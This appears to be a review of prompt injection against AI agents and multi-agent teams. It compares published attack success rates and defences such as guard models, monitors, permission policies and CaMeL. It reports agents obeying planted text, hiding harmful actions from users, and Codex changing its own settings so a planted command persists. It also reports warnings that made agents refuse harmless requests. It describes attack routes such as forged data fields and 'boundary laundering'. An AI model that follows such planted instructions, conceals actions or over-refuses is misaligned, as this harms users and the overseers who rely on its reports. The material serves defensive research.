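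Companies disagree about who should fix such weaknesses. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports OX Security's claim that Anthropic's official MCP software lets anyone who can configure a server run any command on the machine that hosts it. Anthropic does not consider this a valid vulnerability, because a user has to approve the configuration change. That answer is reasonable for people who set up their own computers, but less convincing for an online service that accepts configurations from strangers. OX Security says it ran commands on six companies' live services.

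### Attempts against real users

Almost all of these attacks are demonstrations by researchers. Manifold ran its attack on a local copy of Microsoft's server, and Glow Labs, which studied the abandoned MCP servers, has seen no one exploit the flaw in the browser tool. As part of its research, Tenet confirmed that its method worked against more than 100 real targets.

Forever Security found a hostile file on a customer's computer. Help Net Security reports that the file was disguised as engineering guidelines for OpenAI's Codex and was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack. Nobody knew how the file got there, but Forever points out that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

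The firm recreated the attack, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware, and Codex ran the planted command in more than 90% of attempts. Codex first changed its own computer-wide settings, so every later session would run the command again, whatever project the user opened.

OX Security examined 542,207 software components for hostile material between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 22% of the MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious contained prompt injections or poisoned tool descriptions, as did 26% of the flagged agent skills. Of those skills, 44% told agents to send data out. These percentages cover only flagged components and don't show how many agents followed the instructions.

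## What the reported attack success rates measure

Published attack success rates range from under 1% to 100%, and much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, has at least five published rates for indirect prompt injection:

| What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in a public competition | 0.5% |
| Reruns of attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
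| Competition scenarios that somebody beat at least once | 35% |
| Attacks on a web-browsing agent by an attacker who adapts to its responses | 8.0% |
| The same kind of browser attack, with improved safeguards around the model | 1.4% |

The first three come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and the last two come from Anthropic. All five can be correct at once.

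### What the 2026 competition counted

The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with government AI institutes in Britain and the US and several of the companies whose models were tested. In each scenario, an agent working alone had an innocent task, and the participant could write text at one fixed place in the material the agent would read, such as the body of an email. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

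The reported rates depend on the denominator. Participants could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, so many obvious failures were never submitted. The 8,648 successful attacks are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Counted by scenario, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The definition of success was also strict. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and then give the user a final answer that hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the second requirement in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Counting only the action would have given a rate almost twice as high for the same behaviour.

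Participants had more access than most real attackers. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. That description seems too strong, because the average includes many attempts by inexperienced participants, and a skilled attacker with time and software could succeed more often.

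The success rate also depends on which attacks are used. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks in this set that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at rates between 44% and 81%. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so a benchmark built from attacks on weak models can make a strong model look almost immune.

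This also complicates comparisons between old and new models. The reruns succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the collection includes attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

### How repeated attempts change the rate

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes the ordinary attack success rate from *Success@N*, the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Lupinacci and colleagues use this kind of measure when they count the models that ran the malware for at least one of six prompts.

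According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached about 95% after 15 attempts and nearly 100% after 200. Attacks evidently fail almost every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so the single-attempt rate isn't enough to calculate the rate for many attempts. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

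Repetition also raised the success rate in a very small test of agents connected through A2A. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one prompt failed in all five trials when the researchers sent it once, but succeeded in three of five when they repeated it up to 15 times.

### The newest models, tested alone

On a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The comparison comes from Anthropic, and the news report does not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol ran with any of OpenAI's usual safeguards.

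The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 3.7% attack success rate against Opus 5 as a browser agent without added safeguards. With software that screens what the model reads and blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Because the second result includes these safeguards, a comparison with another company's bare model should use the 3.7% figure.

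Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested as a coding and computer-use agent. A model's resistance to injection is therefore a poor predictor of how it handles a malicious user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted adaptive attackers nearly as well as Anthropic's strongest models. It did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface.

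All these results are for agents working alone. One Anthropic system card divides its injection tests into tool use, coding, computer use and browser use, and has no heading for sub-agents. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published an injection success rate for a model that delegates to sub-agents, although both sell products that do so.

### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a team of agents that analyses financial documents in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The team has an orchestrator and five other agents, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. They defined 14 *attack vectors*, or routes for hostile text, and wrote 50 attack texts for each. A *scope violation* is an action by an agent outside its permitted role.

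| Attack category | Examples | Vectors | Success with ordinary instructions | Success with four added defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection by the user | Overriding the orchestrator's instructions | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Injection through tool outputs | Poisoned documents; altered tool descriptions | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Injection through agents' messages | Hostile text in a report; imitation of system messages | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
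| Manipulation of the orchestrator | Sending tasks to the wrong agent; preventing the job from ending | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

Poisoned documents had the highest success rate of any vector, at 48%. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded more often overall than attacks through agents' messages, so the most effective category was one that a single agent would also face. The system had no single-agent version for comparison.

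The tests used three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and the published rate for each vector is the highest of the three. Selecting the highest rate inflates the results even when the models are equally vulnerable. If each had a true rate of 30%, the highest of three samples of 50 would average about 35%.

The paper's best-known figure is that 67% of agents, or four of six, committed at least one scope violation. The list of vectors names only four agents as targets: the orchestrator and the retrieval, code and analysis agents. The other two, the compliance and output agents, could have been targets only in the two vectors aimed at "any" agent. If the four named agents are the ones that failed, the 67% largely reflects which agents the researchers chose to attack.

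The four defences were signed messages, checks on text passing between agents, tool permissions limited by role, and a monitor for unusual communication. Signing alone reduced the success rate of attacks through agents' messages from 31% to 2.8%, and the text checks reduced the rate for attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%. The monitor reduced the rate for orchestrator manipulation from 28% to 4.5%. Limiting permissions blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role but did not change the overall rate for attacks through agents' messages.

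The result for signing is surprising because a signature, like the tags Lee and Tiwari tested, shows who sent a message, not who first wrote its contents. The improvement may depend on how the hostile messages entered the system during the test.

Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together reduced the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the four categories in their results average 3.2% when each vector counts equally. The rates with all four defences also do not match whole numbers of successes in tests of 50 texts per vector. For example, 200 attempts through agents' messages could give 1.0% or 1.5%, but not the reported 1.2%. Either the defended tests used a different sample or the paper contains errors. The large reduction may still be real, but the exact residual rate deserves little weight.

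The comparison also favours the defences. The researchers rewrote attack texts that failed against the original instructions, but tested the new defences with a fixed set. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts might do better. Paul and Nandy's conference slides show a success rate above 85% for adaptive attackers, but this figure comes from a review of other studies, not from their own system.

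The defences add about 225 milliseconds to a job with 15 messages. The classifier in the text checks wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each message, about 29% of such jobs would have at least one false alarm:

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁵ ≈ 0.29

### Benchmarks built for teams of agents

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents on 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The attacks include *impersonation*, in which the request falsely claims to come from someone in authority. Others involve a *Byzantine agent*, which sabotages the work with wrong or nonsensical output, *colluding agents*, which cooperate on a malicious goal, or *contradicting agents*, which deliberately give conflicting information.

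The table gives the average success rate across ten models in three AutoGen arrangements. The models include GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B, so the rates are out of date.

| Attack | Magentic-One | Fixed order | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
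| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |

The attacks in this table rarely failed because an agent recognised them. Indirect injection against GPT-4o in Magentic-One succeeded in 8% of cases, but the model refused in only 2%. In the other 90%, it tried to carry out the malicious task and failed. The low rates for colluding agents are also partly due to the scoring, because in several cases one agent completed the malicious task but the attack was counted as a failure because its partner did not.

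Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that teams built in CrewAI are safer than those built in AutoGen. For teams with an orchestrator, that conclusion depends on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It scores 76.9 for safety in CrewAI, mainly because it refuses so often, and this raises the seven-model average to 37.1. The other six models average 30.5 in CrewAI and 30.9 in AutoGen's Magentic-One. For teams that work in a fixed order, CrewAI keeps an advantage without Llama, at 26.7 compared with 21.3 for AutoGen.

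A newer benchmark, *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of team. It tested six systems with 1,356 cases on mathematics, code, science and medicine. The attacker can alter what an agent reads, change one agent's role description or tamper with messages between agents. The attacker tries to hijack the system, disrupt its work or extract confidential information. The tests again used older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B).

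With GPT-4o-mini, hijacking succeeded in 100% of coding cases in MetaGPT and in a system where agents debate the answer. It never succeeded in medical cases in CAMEL, a system of agents playing complementary roles. But CAMEL solved only 7% of the medical tasks without an attack, and An and colleagues think it often failed at the injected task too. They found the same problem with a defence called AGrail, which reduced hijacking of MetaGPT on coding tasks from 79% to 12% but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks solved without an attack from 58% to 7%.

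One attack went from near-certain success to frequent failure when researchers changed only the agents' roles and kept the communication network the same. A success rate reported for "a centralised system" or "a chain of agents" may therefore not apply to another system with the same layout.

Researchers have started to reuse both benchmarks, so it again matters whether a result counts scenarios or runs. *CASPIAN* (2026), a study of attack detection, runs 727 of their scenarios in each of four frameworks, which produces 2,908 records but covers only 727 different situations. Fixed benchmarks also become less informative over time. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, warns that tests with prewritten attacks can create a "false sense of security", because a defence can score well by refusing broadly even if it can't handle an attack that depends on what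 the agent has just read.

### How much a zero proves

An attack that never succeeds in a small test may still work quite often. The *95% Wilson interval* is a standard way to express this. It contains every true rate p that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors. For zero successes in n independent runs, the condition is

p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

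p ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

| Runs without a success | Highest rate in the interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 129 | 2.9% |
| 180 | 2.1% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

If ten attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be more than one in four. The five trials of the A2A system were too few to show even that a single attempt usually fails. The 129 browser scenarios are much better evidence, but even if they are a fair sample of the situations that matter, the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

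The formula assumes that runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same attack text often are not. If each of g texts runs m times and the results for one text have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

gm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 18 texts are run ten times each and the correlation between runs of the same text is 0.5, the 180 runs provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. If no attack succeeds, the upper confidence limit on the success rate is then about 10.5% instead of 2.1%.

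Dziemian and colleagues report a 4.82% success rate for tool use in the competition, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because participants made a very large number of attempts, but a few skilled participants contributed many of the successes, and all the attempts fell within a few dozen scenarios. A second competition with other people and scenarios could easily produce a rate outside that interval. The competition's other published intervals have the same weakness.

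### Why a multi-agent claim needs a single agent

If an attack succeeds against a team in 60% of runs, the rate might be the same for one agent with the same model. To find out what the team adds, researchers need to run both:

effect of the team = success rate with the team − success rate with one agent

A fair comparison between a single agent and a team uses the same model, hostile content, number of attempts and definition of success for both. The single agent also needs the same tools as the whole team combined. Otherwise, it may be safer only because it cannot carry out the attack. In Malla and Siby's browser experiments, which met most of these conditions, the team leaked session tokens far more often than the single agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but less often with GPT-5.2.

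Even a matched comparison does not show why the team is worse. If four agents each read the hostile text and each has an independent 10% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one obeys is 34%. Using more agents therefore adds a real danger even if they don't trust each other. Separating the effect of trust from the effect of numbers would require another test in which the same number of agents read the text but cannot exchange messages.

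Researchers also need runs without an attack, because a model may produce the attacker's preferred result by itself. In *LongPIBench* (2026), one small DeepSeek model did so in 2% of email summaries with no injected text, compared with 79% under the strongest prewritten attack.

Detecting a difference in attack success rates between two versions requires larger samples than are common in this field. With 50 cases per version, the difference between rates of 30% and 40% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. A study would need roughly 350 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or fewer if both versions face the same cases and tend to fail on the same ones.

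The table lists the main studies with the comparison that each one offers. The rates in different rows do not form a ranking.

| Study | Scenario | Models | Unit | Rate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and colleagues | False error leads a team to run malicious code | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 | Run | 45–64% on average | Older injection templates; direct request |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | One agent asks another to run malware | 18 models from 2025 or earlier | Model that fails at least once in six prompts | 100% | Same models by two other routes, with different prompts |
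| Malla and Siby | Forum post leads to stolen session tokens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Run | 47–75% | One agent with the same tools: 6–75% |
| Wang and Mannby | Cheaper agent reads forged records | Claude Opus 5 with Haiku 4.5 | Question, stacked forgery | 42% | Opus 5 reads the files itself: 0.6% |
| Arora and colleagues | Team receives a harmful task | GPT-4o | Task completed | 16–99% | One agent: 46–82% |
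| Kothamasu and colleagues (DecompBench) | One agent receives a harmful task in separate steps | Seven, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Task completed | 32–68% | Whole task: 0–16% |
| Lee and Tiwari (Prompt Infection) | Instruction copies itself between agents | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Run | About 14% more successes than the control on GPT-4o, with shared history | Injection that does not copy itself |
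| Naik and colleagues (OMNI-LEAK) | Planted database text leads to a data leak | Five models from 2025 | Run | From none to about one in four | Database agent alone, in a variant of the attack |
| Paul and Nandy | 14 attacks on a six-agent team | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B | Attempt, highest of three models | 31% overall | Same team with added defences; no single agent |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | Six attacks on four-agent teams | Ten, from GPT-4 to Qwen3 | Case | 3–82% on average | Harmless tasks; no single agent |
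| An and colleagues | Attacks through one agent or its messages | GPT-4o-mini in the main results | Case | 0–100% for hijacking | Same tasks without an attack; no single agent |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Public competition against lone agents | 13, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Attempt | 0.5–8.5% | No team |

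## Which defences stop unsafe instructions between agents

Developers can try to stop unsafe instructions by inspecting the text that agents read or by limiting what agents can do. Text inspection includes warnings in an agent's instructions, guard models that classify messages, and monitors that follow a whole job. It is easy to add to an existing system, but it works only if a model or classifier recognises the attack. Limits on action include narrow permissions, fixed rules about which agent may call which, and designs that keep outside text away from the planner. These limits can work even when a model is fooled, but someone has to write the rules, and the system loses some flexibility.

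### Warnings and planted memories

The simplest defence is a line in each agent's standing instructions warning it about suspicious messages. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of such warnings in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, let the agents start on a harmless research project, and then sent one of them a malicious order meant to make the lab's robot cause an explosion. They never sent the order to the agent in charge of the robot, because that agent would probably have carried it out without spreading it.

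The alternative to a warning was a "vaccine", a false memory placed at the start of an agent's history. The memory showed the agent receiving a malicious message on an unrelated subject and handling it safely. Warnings and vaccines each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses malicious instructions, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop them from spreading. A second experiment measured cooperation as the share of odd but harmless requests that the agents carried out.

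| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The models were 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these rates are dated. Each safety figure covers 180 runs, and the active memory beat the two warnings by only four or five runs, which could easily be chance. The loss of cooperation is much clearer. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion with either warning, but it carried out only 26% of the harmless requests with the passive warning and 17% with the active one, compared with 92% without a warning.

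Peigné and colleagues' results show reduced collaboration only for the warnings, although they say in their summary that the defences tend to reduce it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes the memories as preserving cooperation, which fits these results better. The cooperation test used deliberately strange requests, so warnings may harm routine work less. The attacks were also simple, and a memory of refusing one kind of message may not help against a subtler one.

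Warnings remain unreliable for teams of agents, even with newer models. Most of the teams in Malla and Siby's 2026 experiments leaked session tokens despite the warnings.

### Why a filter for commands misses forged facts

A filter that looks for commands misses hostile text that contains none. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe such attacks in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. In *agent data injection*, the attacker disguises text as a fact that the system itself recorded, such as the sender of an email, the author of a comment or the result of an earlier check.

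Tools usually return information as records with labelled fields, separated by punctuation. In an email record, the mail service fills in the sender, while whoever wrote the email controls the body. An ordinary program reads the punctuation by strict rules, but a language model infers the structure from what the text looks like. If part of the body resembles a new record, the model may treat it as a separate email from someone who never sent one, such as the finance director. This can happen even when the imitation uses the wrong punctuation.

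Let I be the instructions in an agent's context, T the data that the system vouches for, and U the data that outsiders can write. The attacker's text, A, always arrives as part of U. An ordinary injection succeeds when the model behaves as if A were an instruction:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection succeeds when the model behaves as if A were trusted data:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

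Most defences protect the boundary between I and everything else, but do little to protect the one between T and U. When that boundary fails, the agent still does exactly what the user asked, but with false information.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one case, a developer asks the agent to apply a fix from a project's maintainer, and a stranger's comment appears to come from that maintainer. In another, a forged record makes the agent treat a code change as already inspected, so it moves to merge code it never read. All three products ask the developer for approval first, but the explanation they show is based on the same forged facts. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, and that the researchers knew of no shipped or planned fix.

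To compare defences, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the model. Planted orders succeeded only 0.2% of the time with no added defence. Forged facts succeeded about half the time:

| Defence | What it does | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injections in incoming text | 50.0% |
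| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then lets other agents carry out the plan | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Adds an unpredictable tag to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps outside data away from the planning model | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks data and checks rules before each action | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks each action against a policy | 22.2% |
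| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between pieces of data | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, flagged 326 of 935 planted orders and none of the 108 forged facts. Almost all of the planted orders would have failed against GPT-5.2 anyway, so the guard could have added little protection against them.

With 108 attacks, the rates between 22% and 29% are too close to rank. Strict CaMeL's rate of zero is clearly lower than the others, although its true rate could be as high as 3.4%. The normal version would probably have done better without a bug that made it lose track of where some data came from. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

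Random labels work because an attacker can't imitate a field whose name changes unpredictably. They fail when the agent processes a whole list, such as every payment in an account it is adding up, because it includes a false entry without needing its label. Removing suspicious punctuation also reduces the attacks, but it breaks links and file paths that the agent needs. In tests on structured records, this lowered the models' accuracy without an attack from 81–85% to 68–72%.

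These experiments used single agents, but a report from one agent to another mixes the same two kinds of data. The office assistant's orchestrator has to determine whether "the file would not open" came from the file reader's software or from the supplier. A filter for commands won't identify the source if the report is one block of prose.

Attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many of those that inspect text.

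### Monitors that see more of the job

AlignmentCheck reads an agent's entire history and checks whether its actions match the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 forged-data attacks and sent the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one. The actions did match the request, so detecting these attacks required checking the information behind the actions.

A monitor that checks the whole job is more useful when somebody has split a harmful task among several agents, as in the office assistant's customer-list leak. The software would have to send the monitor the purchasing manager's request, every delegated task and every report. This requires extra model calls and puts the company's sensitive data in one more place. The monitor also couldn't check the tools or plans of agents outside the company, because A2A doesn't share them.

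An agent with the complete record can still miss the harm in it, as the earlier tests of single agents with divided tasks showed. A separate monitor may do better because its only task is to look for harm.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, built a monitor that tries to find which piece of text caused an action. As a language model writes a tool call, it gives different weights, called *attention*, to different parts of its context. The monitor combines these weights across the model's layers, and a small neural network trained on them picks out the passage that acted as an instruction. Ordinary software then looks up who supplied the passage and blocks the call if

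authority of the supplier < authority the action requires

Across ten agent configurations, the monitor caught 93.4% of unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 6.7% of authorised ones. That false-alarm rate is a problem in a busy system. If one tool call in 1,000 followed a planted instruction, there would be about 72 false alarms for every attack caught. If errors were independent, a harmless job with 15 tool calls would have about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm.

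The monitor needs access to the model's internal workings. A company that runs its own model can provide this, but one that rents a model over the internet has to rely on the provider. Delegation can also hide where an instruction came from. In the office assistant, the code runner gets its instruction from the orchestrator, which has the authority to give it. The monitor would detect the problem only if the instruction still carried a label naming the supplier after both handovers.

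### A permission check that ignores the text

In their structural-containment study, Safin and colleagues tested a final check that doesn't read the agents' messages. Their pipeline ends with an executor that can change a database of 1,000 email records. They gave the pipeline 60 tasks, 36 legitimate and 24 illegitimate, and ran each task three times per condition. The language model was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google.

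Before each action, the protected executor required a signed, single-use approval for that task. It also checked the action against a *policy*, ordinary software that received only the action and the data it would touch. Together, the two checks prevented the forged approvals described in the opening section from causing any unauthorised change.

A further test ran the signature check and the policy separately against an attacker who had stolen the signing key. The signature check alone gave the same results as no protection, because the attacker could sign the forged approvals. The policy alone let no unsafe action through, because it determines whether an action may be approved at all, whoever signs the approval. Signatures would still stop an attacker without the key, but this test did not measure that.

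The policy contains no language model, so persuasive text can't affect its answer. Its result of zero is therefore more dependable than a zero from a model that happened to refuse every time. But the policy must also be correct, and in the main experiment the researchers derived it from the same labels they used for scoring, so it was certain to succeed if the software worked. They repeated the test with a short list of permitted actions written without those labels, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. However, the same team wrote both the list and the labels, for only 13 types of action, and a real company would have to account for many more exceptions.

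The second attack put a forged approval in a document that the pipeline's researcher agent retrieved. The forgery never led the validator to approve an unsafe task, but it caused the validator to reject 49.1% of legitimate tasks. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would have been quite successful. The permission check could not prevent this disruption because it can block actions but cannot restore a task that the validator has rejected.

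Safin and colleagues therefore added a model between the researcher and the validator to filter out claims that somebody had already approved the task. Wrong rejections fell to 7.4%, which made the system useful again. The validator then approved three of 72 unsafe tasks, and the policy blocked all three. The forged approvals were very obvious, so the filter would probably miss more of a careful attacker's claims.

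### Permissions that shrink at each delegation

A policy at the end of the chain is easier to write if every agent has only the permissions its part needs. Cai and colleagues, who studied what new sub-agents inherit, propose a central registry of permissions that the software consults whenever an agent tries to use a resource. Their rule for a sub-agent b is

access(b) ⊆ resources allowed for b's role

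They also propose that a sub-agent receive only the part of its parent's memory that its role requires. A sub-agent created to tell jokes would then get neither a terminal nor the parent's stored instructions.

A limit by role does not by itself make permissions shrink. If the code runner could create a helper with the role of mail agent, the helper would be able to send mail even though the code runner could not. To prevent this, the system also has to limit each task to what its parent task allows:

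permissions(sub-task) ⊆ permissions(parent task) ∩ needs of the role

The purchasing manager's request covers reading the quotes, looking up last year's purchases, comparing the figures and writing to finance. Based on this request, the system allows the code runner only to calculate with two sets of figures. Any helper it creates can have at most the same permission. The system has to derive these limits from the manager's request before any agent reads the supplier's file. Otherwise, the supplier could influence the limits too.

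The measured effect of narrow permissions depends on the attack's goal. Paul and Nandy's role limits helped against tool misuse but not, overall, against attacks through agents' messages. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Progent's policies worked when they covered the detail the attacker had falsified, such as a recipient, but many attacks succeeded when the policies didn't cover that detail.

### Keeping outside text out of the plan

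Developers can also set in advance which agents each agent may call. If the office assistant's code runner may act only after the database agent, the system rejects the hijacked sequence that goes straight from the reader to the code runner. As in a fixed-order team, the attacker's false fix could still reach the code runner in the instruction it receives, so the rules have to protect the instruction as well as the order.

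In software, *control-flow integrity* means that a program can follow only the paths its rules permit. An agent's permitted paths come from a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a new branch.

Several designs aim to stop unsafe instructions between agents. One is *plan-then-execute*, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss in their 2025 paper on design patterns for agents. The agent settles its list of actions before it reads outside data, so an attacker can no longer add actions but may still influence what goes into them. This explains why IsolateGPT, a design of this kind, did little against forged facts.

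CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on Simon Willison's proposal to use two models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads outside text and extracts the values the program needs. The software stores these values under names such as "quotes", and the planning model refers to the names without seeing the values.

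CaMeL also adapts Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains that the software labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule checks the action and these labels, then allows or denies the call. For example, a rule might allow salary data to be sent only to people allowed to read it.

### Why protecting each agent is not enough

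In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents is secure when CaMeL protects each agent. They built an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all with GPT-5.2, and asked the team to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

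The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs they would have run without the attack, because neither planning model received the planted text. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that instruction as its user's request, so its planning model processed the planted order as trusted text and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*.

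They also prove that the problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data and an agent can pass the result of one call into the next. If the agent that reads the data has a sub-agent, some request will make it put the data into that sub-agent's instruction. If it has only a parent, the parent can call it a second time with an instruction based on its first answer. In both cases, outside data shapes a plan. The proof shows that such requests exist but not how often people make them.

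The *multi-CaMeL* defence splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The instruction must not depend on any tool's output. The data carries its labels, and the receiving agent's planning model can't see its contents. Software enforces the split, so the defence doesn't rely on the orchestrator to keep outside text out of its instructions.

With this in place, the purchasing manager's request to the office assistant would go as follows when one quote contains the false error message:

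1. The orchestrator's planning model sees only the request. Its program collects the quotes and last year's prices, has the code runner compare them and sends the result to finance. It also includes a branch that alerts the manager if a price is missing.
2. The reader opens the hostile file. Its second model looks for a price, finds only the supposed error and fix, and returns them as data.
3. The orchestrator's program stores that data without showing it to the planning model. No price is there, so the program takes the branch that alerts the manager.
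4. The code runner never receives the fix. Even if the program had passed it the supplier's text, its instruction would still have been to compare two sets of figures, with the text in the separate data part.

The supplier has prevented the comparison but has not run any code. But a false price would pass through every step and spoil the result, because the plan needs a price and the supplier is the proper source for it.

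To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams with an orchestrator and two to four sub-agents. Each model faced 949 attacks in each version:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
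| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL in each agent stopped all but about nine of 4,745 attacks, and all of those got through by boundary laundering. An attacker who targeted the handovers between agents would presumably succeed more often than this benchmark's attacks did. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even when it had no added defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove it is immune.

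They also tried the database leak that Naik and colleagues devised, with CaMeL in each agent, and it failed in all five trials. Five trials alone are very weak evidence. A better reason to expect failure is that planted text can't add a query for the private table to the database agent's program.

The guarantee covers hierarchies in which each sub-agent has one parent. Agents that pass messages as equals or share memory would need further rules. The data-tracking software also has a known gap. It can leave a value marked as trusted even when untrusted data determined which value the program chose, so an instruction might still depend on outside text.

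### What strict separation costs

Orchestrators are used because they can change course, and a plan written in advance takes away much of that freedom. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers processing outside data in isolation effective, but similarly objects that it limits an agent's ability to combine information from several sources. The results for strict CaMeL support the objection. The defence stopped every forged-data attack, but GPT-5.2 completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 86.5% without it.

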